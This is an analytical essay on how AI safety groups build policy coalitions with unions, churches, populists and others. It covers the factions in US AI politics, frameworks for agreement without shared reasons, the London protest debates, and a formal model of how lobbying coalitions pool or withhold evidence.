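# Policy coalitions on AI risk: which groups to recruit, by what criteria, and what joining costs

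## What a policy coalition is and who is active on AI risk

A policy coalition is a set of organisations that stay independent but act together for or against a particular policy. Each member keeps its own leaders, budget and reasons for taking part. If a trade union and a church plan a joint campaign for a bill on children's use of chatbots, they are in a policy coalition, and they can stop working together once the bill has passed.

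AI safety groups are organisations whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes mass harm or human extinction through misuse or loss of human control. They want laws but have too few supporters to get them passed alone, so they look for coalition partners among unions, churches, parents' groups, populist conservatives and some AI companies. The groups disagree about which partners are worth having and how much to give up for them.

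### Movements, parties, petitions and "advocacy coalitions"

A social movement is larger and looser than a policy coalition. Van Dyke and Amos, in *Social movement coalitions*, treat a movement as a network of people and organisations, inside which coalitions form when distinct organisations pool resources for a shared goal. A policy coalition can also include members from outside any movement, such as a company that joins for a single bill. Unlike a political party, a policy coalition runs no candidates of its own and can stay silent on nearly all issues, including taxes and war.

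Signing the same petition doesn't make people a coalition. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training frontier systems, the most capable ones, for at least six months. Signatories agreed with the text when they signed it, but they took on no obligation to one another.

The term most likely to cause confusion is "advocacy coalition", which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith introduced in 1988. Its members share beliefs, which Sabatier and Christopher Weible sort into three layers in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007). Deep core beliefs are about human nature, liberty and equality, and people mostly acquire them in childhood. Policy core beliefs apply these to a whole field, such as water policy in California, and cover how serious the problem is, whose welfare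 counts and how much to leave to markets. Secondary beliefs concern details, like the rules of one programme or the causes of a problem in one place. An advocacy coalition forms when people with similar policy core beliefs also coordinate to a non-trivial degree. It includes legislators, officials, judges and researchers as well as lobbyists, and scholars who use the theory study it over a decade or more.

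A policy coalition needs much less than that. Around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, one camp wants to develop land and another wants to preserve it. Sabatier and Weible note that both might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. If the two camps lobbied for that rule together, they would be a policy coalition with members from rival advocacy coalitions.

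So findings about advocacy coalitions don't automatically apply here. Sabatier and Weible argue that advocacy coalitions take fairly little effort to run because their members already trust each other and see the world the same way, though in 2007 they noted that nobody had yet tested this. A teachers' union and an AI safety group start without that trust and have to build it or work without it.

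### How tightly members tie themselves together

Organisations on the same side of a vote start cooperating only when they share information, such as which senators are wavering. This commits them to little beyond discretion. A joint letter to a committee also commits each member to a published text and publicly associates it with the other signatories, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do further work on the bill.

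Joint lobbying requires more of members, who divide up the legislators, make the same request in every office, and have to stick to it even when one of them is offered a better deal alone. Very little of this is written down. SMACNA's *About Coalition Lobbying*, a guide from an American association of sheet-metal contractors, says that most lobbying coalitions are informal and have no staff or budget of their own. Someone convenes the interested parties regularly, and each organisation uses its own people and money. The guide adds that a coalition gives "cover" to a member that doesn't want to be the only public voice for a position.

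A shared budget makes a coalition harder to leave, because a member that has helped pay for a lobbyist or an advertising campaign loses its say over how that money is used if it quits. The members also have to agree on who decides how to spend the budget. The tightest arrangement is a common organisation with its own name, staff and board. It can adopt a position that one of its members dislikes, and that member must then accept the position or resign, perhaps in public.

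Real coalitions mix these forms. *The Critics are Right*, by Bracy, describes one that has a standing agenda on AI and is led by a single member, TechEquity, a Californian advocacy organisation. Its more than 40 groups come from labour, civil rights, economic justice, consumer protection and privacy, but Bracy describes the whole coalition as left-leaning.

### Why AI safety groups look for allies

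Sabatier and Weible list six resources with which coalitions influence policy: members or friends in positions of legal authority, public opinion, information, people who will turn out and act, money, and skilful leaders. AI safety groups are strong in information. They employ or can call on researchers who understand the technology, and lawmakers listen to them as experts. But they have few people who will turn out, because most are small organisations of professional staff. A big union or church has members in most congressional districts who vote, phone their representatives and fill hearing rooms.

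AI safety groups face richer opponents, but they are not always outspent. In September 2026, Gage's field guide to AI politics, *The AI Factions*, listed more than $110 million in the political network of Meta, the owner of Facebook, and $75.8 million disclosed by Leading the Future, a group funded by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president. Public First Action, the best-funded group in favour of AI rules, had disclosed $20 million, all of it from the AI company Anthropic. But the post-election edition (Gage, 2026) shows that committees on the safety and populist side spent more on that year's candidates than those in Leading the Future's camp. Much of the money that lets safety groups compete comes from inside the industry they want to regulate.

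Official interest is also unreliable. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, which was renamed the AI Action Summit and where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. One of her answers is to take the level of interest as given and write proposals that reduce AI risk while serving another goal governments already have. One example is preparing for a large AI-assisted cyberattack on national infrastructure. She insists that the second purpose must be genuine. A proposal that serves two purposes has two sets of possible supporters, and this is the main reason to seek allies.

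Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) argue that groups build coalitions out of weakness, which describes AI safety groups fairly well. They were trying to explain why most studies of lobbying coalitions had found no effect on success, or even a negative one. If groups turn to allies mainly when they expect to lose, coalitions will have poor records even where the allies helped.

### Six factions

Gage is executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, and her guide sorts the people active in American AI politics into six factions.

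- The Tech Right expects abundance from AI, believes that regulation protects established firms and helps China, and wants one federal law in place of the states' laws. Its best-known donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- AI Safety holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and wants binding rules for the leading developers now, with support from both parties. The faction is wider than the AI safety groups, since Gage places Anthropic's political money in it. It also has a purist wing that would shut the technology's development down altogether.
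- AI Ethics concentrates on harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and discrimination. It has influence, in Gage's judgement, but no election money.
- AI Populists care less about what AI is than about who controls it. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund the faction's election work, and many in it want a moratorium on new data centres.
- MAGA Populists are conservatives from Donald Trump's base who distrust the big technology companies. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes their worries about workers' jobs, about a small and unaccountable elite, and about families and children.
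- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

This list comes from one organisation with a political side, the Higher Ground Institute, which exists to help progressive organisations use new technology. Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* identifies only three groups, and Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* gives another list. Several allies that AI safety groups court don't have their own faction among the six. Churches, parents' groups and libertarians aren't listed, and unions fall into more than one faction because building workers want the data-centre jobs that AI Populists would like to put on hold. Yet Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking to libertarians for common ground on surveillance.

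Knowing a faction's label is also not enough to know who speaks for it. Humans First presents itself as the voice of the MAGA base on AI, but people close to the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. An AI safety group that allied with Humans First hoping to reach the president might get much less access than it expected.

The distance between two factions is also a poor predictor of hostility between them. In *the devil you know*, Leicht observes that the AI Safety camp is probably the most pro-technology of the Tech Right's opponents, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, attacked it repeatedly. Leicht attributes this partly to old quarrels within Silicon Valley and partly to the safety movement's own mistakes. AI Safety and AI Ethics also quarrel, though Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe them as overlapping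 communities. They say the tensions became widely known through the 2023 pause letter, which critics from AI Ethics said gave too much attention to speculative risks and too little to present harms.

The factions use the word "safety" differently. According to Gage, AI Safety uses it to refer to extinction, AI Ethics to bias and discrimination, and MAGA Populists to the protection of children, while the Tech Right sees it as a disguised attempt by companies to capture their regulators.

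### The American machinery

Most of the fights over AI law since 2024 have taken place in the United States, and they depend on a few institutions that people in other countries rarely need to know about.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed little AI regulation, so people who want rules have turned to the states. Companies that dislike the resulting state laws have asked Congress to preempt them. In 2025 the Tech Right's allies tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Gage credits a "horseshoe coalition" of the left-wing senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders and the populist conservatives Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley. This uses "coalition" loosely, since people can oppose the same clause without planning together.

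A second attempt followed, through the annual defence bill. Then in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal funds from them. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote that the order "neutered" the states' power to regulate AI. That seems too strong, because a president can't repeal a state law by order. A state willing to go to court and risk the money can keep its law until a judge or Congress removes it. But the threat may well deter other states from passing one.

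Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because it takes 60 to end debate and force a decision. Neither party has held that many seats since 2010. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority under a special procedure, which is one reason people try to attach other measures to them. Outside that procedure, a federal AI law almost always needs senators from both parties. Sabatier and Weible conclude more generally that the more consensus a political system demands, the stronger the incentive to build inclusive coalitions and compromise with opponents.

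Most of the political money passes through advocacy nonprofits and super PACs. An advocacy nonprofit, often called a 501(c)(4) after a section of the US tax code, may lobby without limit and do some election work, and it generally doesn't have to name its donors in public. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend without limit on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, and it must report its donors. An ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), can offer donors a tax deduction but may lobby only a little and may not back candidates.

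Political organisers often pair an advocacy nonprofit with a super PAC. Public First Action is an advocacy nonprofit with separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans. Leading the Future is a super PAC with a linked nonprofit, Build American AI, which had disclosed no donors by September 2026. When a nonprofit passes money to a super PAC, the public filing may show only the nonprofit's name. Neither kind of body is a policy coalition in itself, since its donors need not be organisations and need not agree on anything beyond giving money.

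Policymaking works differently in other countries, and there is little evidence from them on AI. Sabatier and Weible describe the Netherlands and Austria as countries where a few central associations bargain with the government under strong norms of compromise. In Britain, a governing party with a secure majority can usually pass the laws it wants. An AI safety group in London may therefore get further by persuading one minister than by recruiting many allies, so advice from Washington about broad coalitions may apply less well there.

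## How much agreement allies need

Organisations can campaign together while agreeing on very little. Some share a goal, such as preventing human extinction, and look for policies that serve it. Others want the same policy for different reasons. A common opponent can also unite allies. In 2025 one brought left-wing and populist conservative senators together against a moratorium on state AI laws, though they probably would not have agreed on which laws the states should pass. Some allies share little more than a word, such as "safety", that each understands differently.

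An alliance can rest on a common goal, a shared policy or a shared word, and each kind breaks for a different reason. Organisations with a common goal can lose a vote and move on to another bill. If they share only a policy, they have no reason to stay together once it passes, and they may be on opposite sides of the next one. An opponent can also split its critics by giving some of them what they want. For instance, an AI company could offer parents' groups strict limits on children's accounts and keep fighting safety tests for its most capable models. An alliance based on a shared word lasts only until someone has to define it, as laws often require.

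### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

In the 1990s, the American constitutional scholar Cass Sunstein described how people can agree on a concrete policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. One person may want to protect endangered species because nature has value in itself, and another because an obscure plant might yield a medicine, but both can support the same statute. Judges constantly decide cases together this way, and they would decide very few if they first had to agree on a theory of justice.

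Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to the quarrel between people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term dangers. This is roughly the dispute between AI Ethics and AI Safety, which Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, describe as a feud that helps industry lobbyists. Many on the ethics side regard talk of extinction as shoddy thinking, or as a trick that lets companies distract from the damage their products already do. Many on the safety side consider that damage trivial next to a catastrophe. Party politics makes the quarrel worse, because the ethics camp shares the American left's concerns about labour, race and the environment, while many in the safety camp are closer to libertarians or national security hawks.

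Stix and Maas think the camps can suspend their disagreement under two conditions: it looks intractable, at least in the time available, and some practical problem that they share is urgent. They suggest four areas where this might work:

- norms for publishing research that other people could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-enabled disinformation
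- limits on tools with which authorities could shape what citizens see and believe

Arnold and Toner's proposals are closer to legislation. They want the government to hire more AI experts, fund better ways of measuring what AI systems can do, and run a public register of AI incidents. They also want independent auditors, disclosure by the companies, and clear rules on who pays when AI causes harm. People can support all of this without a view on extinction.

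Stix and Maas cite historical cases as evidence that unity helps a coalition. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems, whereas nanotechnology researchers feuded in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to influence policy. These examples are suggestive, but the paper has only three, and arms control and nanotechnology differed in many other ways.

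They also admit three weaknesses. The agreement may be brittle, because allies who have never examined their differences don't know where it ends. It is also a stopgap, and rushing to campaign for one policy may end a conversation that would have led both camps to prefer another. Worst, careless drafters may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", when they needed something like a certification scheme with named tests. The allies then stop discussing their differences without having agreed on a policy.

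A union or a church also has to explain its position to its members, who will want reasons. The paper doesn't address this difficulty because it is about two groups of experts.

### Alliances that depend on an unclear word

A "conflationary alliance" is held together by a word that its members use in different senses. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Over about ten years, he asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by consciousness. A few meant introspection, while others meant being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, or sensing where their limbs are. Almost all of them valued what they had described, and more than 80% seemed surprised when Critch told them other people's answers. They could all agree that conscious beings matter morally without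 noticing that they meant different things by "conscious".

This is weak as a study of consciousness but more interesting for the mechanism it describes. Critch acknowledges taking few notes and reporting from memory. When a word covers more meanings, more people can rally to it, so the confusion helps the alliance grow. Its members then have a reason to avoid defining the word, because a definition would split them into smaller groups. They needn't do this deliberately, since alliances that happen to leave the word vague will tend to outlast those that don't. Critch mentions "safety" and "alignment" as other possible cases but declines to argue for them. "Safety" seems a good candidate because the factions in American AI politics use it so differently.

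One way to tell Critch's kind of alliance from Sunstein's is to ask each ally to write down what the law should require. If the drafts match, the allies can live with different reasons, but if the drafts differ, they have agreed only on a word. Agreeing only on a word isn't always a mistake. Constitutions often promise something like equality and leave judges to work out what it requires, but this works because people accept the court's interpretation, and a policy coalition has no court to settle disagreements about what its words mean.

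### Whistleblowers, human control and data centres

Whistleblower protection laws come close to Sunstein's model. AI safety groups want engineers to be able to report a dangerous system without losing their jobs. A union can support the same law because it limits an employer's power to punish staff. A conservative who distrusts big technology companies may want to know what the companies are hiding. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act with co-sponsors from both parties.

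The allies still have to agree on which reports the law covers. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 mainly protects employees who report catastrophic risks, so someone who finds racial bias in a hiring tool has to rely on other laws. But the allies can bargain over this, because AI safety groups lose little if the law covers more kinds of reports.

"Human control" has broad appeal, but people mean different things by it. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, cites a poll in which 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. To an AI safety researcher, losing control means that a system resists correction or can't be switched off. Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns mainly against AI's present harms, objects in *Let People Control AI* to technology companies' "undemocratic control" of it. An AI that always obeyed its owner would solve the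 researcher's problem but might make Pull the Plug's worse, because the owner would have a perfectly loyal workforce. A trade unionist might mean that a nurse can overrule a computer program. A coalition can ask for all three kinds of control, but it needs a separate clause for each.

A halt to data centres is harder to classify. The demand is concrete enough to look like an incompletely theorized agreement. Residents worry about water, noise and electricity bills, AI Populists worry about corporate power, and some people in AI safety hope that fewer computers will slow the development of dangerous systems. Yet these reasons soon affect what the rule should be. If a company builds in the next county instead, the residents have won, but the world has as much computing power as before. If it pays for its own electricity and recycles its water, it may satisfy only the residents. The agreement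 is brittle in the way Stix and Maas warn about, because the allies all want a halt but will have trouble when a legislature asks where it should apply, how long it should last and what would end it.

### The case for a single demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. They argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it would kill everybody. Some sympathisers have suggested a simpler message against AI in general, including AI art and robotic weapons. The two men reject this in *Keep the Coalition Large*, an online supplement to the book. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

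1. Everyone has an interest in preventing a rogue superintelligence, whatever they think of AI art, drones or self-driving cars.
2. The danger is urgent and differs in kind from other problems with AI, so people can set those problems aside to deal with it.
3. A ban needs the support of many countries and factions, which are themselves divided. The people who agree on everything are too few.
4. Each further demand drives away people who disagree with it.
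5. The ban should therefore be the coalition's only demand, and people with other concerns about AI should pursue them separately.

The Cold War is a precedent for cooperation despite deep disagreement. East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat, but both regarded nuclear war as a separate danger, and they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

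Yudkowsky and Soares are happy to work with people who care more about other issues than AI risk. A union could join their coalition and keep campaigning about wages, as long as other members don't have to support its wage policy.

The fourth premise is incomplete, because a further demand may also attract people. This matters most for those who don't accept that superintelligence is dangerous. They want to survive like everyone else, but if they don't think AI threatens their survival, a coalition with one demand has nothing to offer them. The Cold War parallel is weaker here too, because both governments already believed in the nuclear danger and each had something the other wanted.

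Still, a bigger coalition can be worse for the original cause. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 organisations support a ban on superintelligence. They add a halt to data centres, which brings in 60 more and drives away 20, leaving 140. If 50 of the newcomers would settle for the halt alone, only 90 organisations will insist on the ban, fewer than at the start. A coalition can easily miss this loss if it counts its members without asking which demands they would trade away.

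### The case for a platform of many issues

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026 by Transformer, an online magazine about AI, makes the opposite case, largely through interviews with organisers. Alex McCoy, who heads left-wing coalition work at Humans First, argues that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone and needs allies with power of their own. McCoy thinks the people who turn out will do so over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

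John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to approach the issue by "side roads". He wants them to seek out parents worried about their children and people with a data centre going up nearby. McCoy argues that such concerns would lead to the same issue because job losses, surveillance and extinction risk all have the same cause: investors and executives who answer to nobody.

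That explanation is the weakest part of the case. A company could compensate the workers it displaces, obey strict privacy laws and still build a system that nobody can control. A publicly owned laboratory could build one too. Making AI companies accountable would surely help, but someone who joined the campaign over jobs might think the problem solved while the catastrophic risk remained.

Leicht, whom the magazine also interviewed, fears that an "omnicause" would end up dropping extinction risk. He adds that the proposals that mobilise people, such as data-centre moratoriums, aren't necessarily good policy, and that a badly run popular movement could damage the experts' credibility. Transformer replies that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns and may need to be combined with other causes to reach lawmakers at all. Some loss of focus over time may be acceptable if the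 alternative is no hearing, but AI safety groups that already get meetings with legislators have more to lose.

### "Big-tent" protests in London

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI, which wants a global pause in developing the most advanced AI, marched with Pull the Plug past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI (2026) listed a third partner, Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies. Campaigners in Britain then argued online about the joint protest.

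Before the march, Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, wrote in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* that most people in AI safety liked "big-tent" protests in theory but had misgivings when they met the actual partners. He had set up a separate sign-up page and demands to keep his group's message on future AI. Sceptics replied that a broad coalition is useful when you have a good policy that lacks votes. They argued that the policies they think would be enough, such as a pause negotiated with China, are so drastic that politicians will accept them only if they understand the danger, and that talking about other harms makes the danger harder to explain.

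Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that around 300 people came, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The 300 included picture-book illustrators angry about AI companies using their work, and many people worried about data centres and water. One guest speaker, who had won a case against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise likes AI progress. The marcher supported the official demand that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic endorse a pause in principle, but was put off by speeches against monopolies and nuclear-powered data centres, and by a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement. They felt like an extra body at a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies, and would probably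 skip another protest organised with a group they disliked. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that attendance had gone up and the "dilution cost" had been low.

The marcher fits Yudkowsky and Soares's fourth premise, which describes someone who agrees with the main demand but leaves because of the others. Nobody has counted how many such people there were, or how many newcomers replaced them. Accounts of the mix on the day also differ. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the two main groups at equal numbers, while a commenter on the marcher's post guessed from sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. Including other grievances doesn't always bring recruits, either. By one organiser's account, an earlier PauseAI appeal to a large online group of artists opposed to AI got no response.

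The groups held separate marches later in the year. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports around 1,000 people at PauseAI's rally on 21 November, which Miller had advertised as a march against AI extinction. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion drew hundreds to a march whose invitation listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment, among other issues, but not extinction. The narrower message seems to have drawn the bigger crowd. This suggests that concern about extinction can bring people to a march, though 1,000 is still a small crowd for London, and the February march may have helped PauseAI find some of those who came.

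### One demand or thirty-three

The Future of Life Institute has organised both kinds of text. Its Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls only for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. A short preamble gives reasons ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, and signatories can support the prohibition for any of them. This makes the statement an almost pure example of an incompletely theorized agreement. According to Hardin, the first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the populist broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

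*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) contains the same demand in nearly the same words, as one of many principles. Others would require labels on AI-generated content, deny legal personhood to AI systems, protect family and faith communities, and impose criminal penalties on executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

Reports differ on the number of principles. The Declaration's page lists 33, in five groups. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a version for people attending the conference that approved the text, lists "Capability Honesty" in two groups. This brings the total to 34 and probably explains the higher figure in some reports.

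Hardin, who works for the institute, says participants wrote the Declaration in several in-person workshops and finalised it after gathering in New Orleans to ratify it. The institute wrote the preamble. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in early January. The participants' page gives the dates as 26 to 28 January, which is more likely to be right because the organisers wrote the page for people who had to book travel. Soares is listed as a participant, but attending doesn't mean he approved of the package of 33 principles.

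The best-known signatories, Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio, signed both texts despite the longer list. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America also backed the Declaration, and its page now lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The individuals include Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

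But signing committed them to very little. Signatories to the participants' version agree with "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, used the same phrase and attached a statement with eight policies of its own, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection. It also warned against treating the adoption of AI as inevitable. If every ally did the same, the coalition would have hundreds of demands and no way of ranking them.

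Some of the principles are also more specific than others. Those on labelling and criminal liability could go into a bill with some work. "Trustworthiness", which calls for AI to be transparent, accountable and reliable, is the sort of vague principle that Stix and Maas worry about. The drafters handled control better, because they put the off-switch and democratic decision-making in separate principles.

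The institute promotes the Declaration with a poll of 1,004 likely voters. Hardin reports that the most popular principles were human control, with 83%, and a ban on exploiting children through emotional attachment to AI, with 77%. The lowest approval shown on the Declaration's page is 69%, for prohibiting superintelligence until someone proves it safe, though the page shows only some of the results and another principle may have scored lower. Even so, 69% is a large majority for the demand closest to what AI safety groups want. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and a senator can't tell from these figures how many people would change their vote over the issue.

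### What Prohibition suggests

The American campaign against alcohol used both methods. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union was founded in 1874. Under its president Frances Willard's "Do Everything" policy, it fought for prohibition along with women's suffrage, prison reform, kindergartens and shorter working hours. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, had one issue. It worked through Protestant churches and urged their members to support whichever candidate would vote against the liquor trade, regardless of his party or whether he drank. In January 1919 the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks.

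Historians usually give the League most of the credit for the amendment, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But the League started almost twenty years after the Union, and by then the Union's members had got lessons on the evils of alcohol into schools across the country. The federal income tax introduced in 1913 had also made the government less dependent on taxing drink, and the First World War turned people against German-American brewers. The Union's wider programme had some success too, as women won the vote nationwide in 1920.

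The League's method also depended on voters who would switch parties over a single issue, and churches supplied thousands of them. AI safety groups have no comparable bloc, and they will struggle to assemble one if extinction really is last among the public's worries about AI. Without those voters, they would lack the League's power to frighten politicians, even if they copied its refusal to take sides on other issues.

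Supporters of the Anti-Saloon League disagreed about the meaning of "intoxicating liquors," which the Eighteenth Amendment banned without defining. In 1919 Congress set the limit at half a percent alcohol, which ruled out ordinary beer and wine. This shocked some of the amendment's backers, who had thought it was aimed at whiskey. A law against superintelligence would need a definition too, perhaps a limit on computing power or on what a system can do, and people who have signed the same one-sentence demand may want very different limits.

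## When a broad coalition persuades lawmakers

In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that people who divide a fixed prize should build a winning coalition no larger than they need, which he called the size principle. If three parties already have a majority in parliament, they gain nothing by inviting a fourth, which would want ministries of its own. An AI safety group that followed this principle would stop recruiting allies once it had enough to pass its bill.

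The principle fits lobbying badly. A law that makes an AI catastrophe less likely protects everyone, so the fortieth organisation to endorse it takes nothing away from the first. An extra ally may ask for changes to the bill, which is a real drawback, but some allies ask for nothing. Lobbyists also don't know how many allies they need. A party leader can count seats, but organisations have no votes in Congress, and nobody knows whether it will take ten letters or a hundred to persuade a hesitant senator. Riker allowed that people who are unsure of the threshold will recruit more allies than they need, to be safe. Even in the Senate, where everyone knows the threshold, the winning side can be far larger than necessary, as when 99 senators voted to drop the moratorium on state AI laws.

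### What lawmakers infer from unlikely allies

Lawmakers vote on far more bills than they can study, so they judge a bill partly by who supports it. Support from organisations that usually oppose each other suggests that the bill won't anger many voters, and that groups with different things to lose have all looked for flaws and found none they couldn't accept. Political scientists call this signalling. Lawmakers can believe the signal because it takes work to send. A union and a business association have to bargain, drop some demands and defend the result to their own members, and they are unlikely to do that for a bill that neither values much.

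A made-up example shows why a coalition's variety can matter more than its size. A senator thinks a bill has a 50% chance of working. A consumer group endorses 90% of workable bills and 60% of unworkable ones, so its support should raise the senator's estimate to 60%. A trade association endorses 40% of workable bills but only 10% of unworkable ones, so its support alone should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. Support from a second consumer group that always signs whatever the first one signs shouldn't change the estimate.

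*Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) applies this idea to the years before the American welfare reform of 1996. Phinney argues that groups lobbying for the poor made up for their limited resources by working with partners unlike themselves, choosing different ones for different issues. For example, opponents of abortion and defenders of abortion rights both campaigned against a "family cap", which would have denied extra benefits for children born to mothers already on welfare. The opponents feared that the cap would lead to more abortions, and the defenders objected to the government penalising women for having children. The Senate took the cap out of its bill in September 1995, though the final law left states free to impose one. Phinney closely studied a single reform, so the evidence is better at showing how such alliances work than how often they win.

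A broad coalition can also put lawmakers off. Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, point out that some powerful people don't want certain groups to work together. A party leader may treat an alliance with groups close to the other party as disloyalty and ignore what it implies about the bill.

### When allies pool evidence and when they hide it

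Signalling theorists usually assume that a coalition gives lawmakers more information than its members would give separately. Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, questions this with a mathematical model in which two groups want to change the law but prefer different versions of the change. Each version is either good or bad, and at the start nobody knows which. A group can pay to investigate a version and then show its finding to a lawmaker. It can hide a finding but can't fake one.

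In Dodyk's numerical example, the lawmaker begins by giving any version a 25% chance of being good. One favourable finding raises this to 60%, and one unfavourable finding lowers it to 10%. These figures imply that an investigation of a good version comes out favourable 72% of the time, and of a bad version 16% of the time. Two favourable findings on the same version therefore raise the chance to about 87%:

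(0.25 × 0.72²) ÷ (0.25 × 0.72² + 0.75 × 0.16²) ≈ 0.87

How much evidence the lawmaker needs depends on the alternative, which may be the current law or the other side's best proposal. Suppose the alternative is strong and the lawmaker wants to be at least 80% sure. One favourable finding isn't enough, so two groups that each push their own version will both fail. They must agree on one version and investigate it in turn, with the second group starting only if the first finds something favourable. This saves effort, and they succeed about 15% of the time. In this case the coalition works as the signalling theorists expect, by pooling evidence that neither group could have supplied alone.

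Now suppose the alternative is weak and the lawmaker needs only a 50% chance that a proposal is good. Either group can win with one favourable finding. If they compete, there is a 51% chance that at least one has such a finding, and whatever the lawmaker adopts has a 60% chance of being good.

If the two groups join forces, one investigates their common version first. If its finding is unfavourable, the other investigates again, and if the second finding is favourable, they show the lawmaker only that one. A version with one favourable and one unfavourable finding has a 33% chance of being good, so the lawmaker would reject it after seeing both. Knowing that the groups may be hiding a finding, the lawmaker who sees a favourable one puts the chance that the version is good at 51% instead of 60%, which is still enough to approve it. The lawmaker approves the coalition's version about 45% of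 the time, and in a third of those cases the coalition has hidden an unfavourable finding.

The lawmaker can't solve this by assuming that any results the groups don't report are unfavorable. Research is expensive, so the groups can plausibly say they did only one study.

A slightly more demanding lawmaker, who needs 55%, would reject the 51% proposal. The groups can still win if the lawmaker has good reason to think that only one of them investigated, because a favourable finding then counts for the full 60%. So one group does the research and the other does none, and the chance of success falls to 30%. Dodyk calls this a moderating coalition. The lawmaker sees less evidence than two competing groups would have produced, although the coalition hides nothing.

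The weak-alternative case may be common in AI policy. Many legislators already want to restrict chatbots that befriend children, and either a parents' group or an AI safety group could probably persuade one of them on its own. If the two groups lobby together, they may prefer not to mention a trial in which teenagers easily got past the age checks. A legislator is more likely to hear about the trial by meeting each group separately and asking what the other would rather not discuss.

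### How far apart the allies can be

Two groups that want almost the same law have little to bargain over, while groups that are far apart may find no compromise worth the work. Dodyk's model makes this precise. A group gains 1 if the lawmaker adopts its ideal version, nothing if the adopted version is one unit away from the ideal, and less than nothing if it is further away. An investigation costs 0.1. For the lawmaker who needs 80%, the formulas give these results:

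- Up to a distance of about 0.79 between the two ideals, the group that proposes the coalition gets its own ideal version. The other would rather go along than lobby separately.
- Between 0.79 and 1.47, the proposer has to give up more and more. Near the upper end it has moved almost four-fifths of the way from its ideal to the midpoint.
- Beyond 1.47, no version repays both groups for the research, and neither lobbies.

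The coalition is most useful to the lawmaker at distances between 1.15 and 1.47. In that range, the groups would give up if they had to act separately, and the lawmaker would hear nothing from them.

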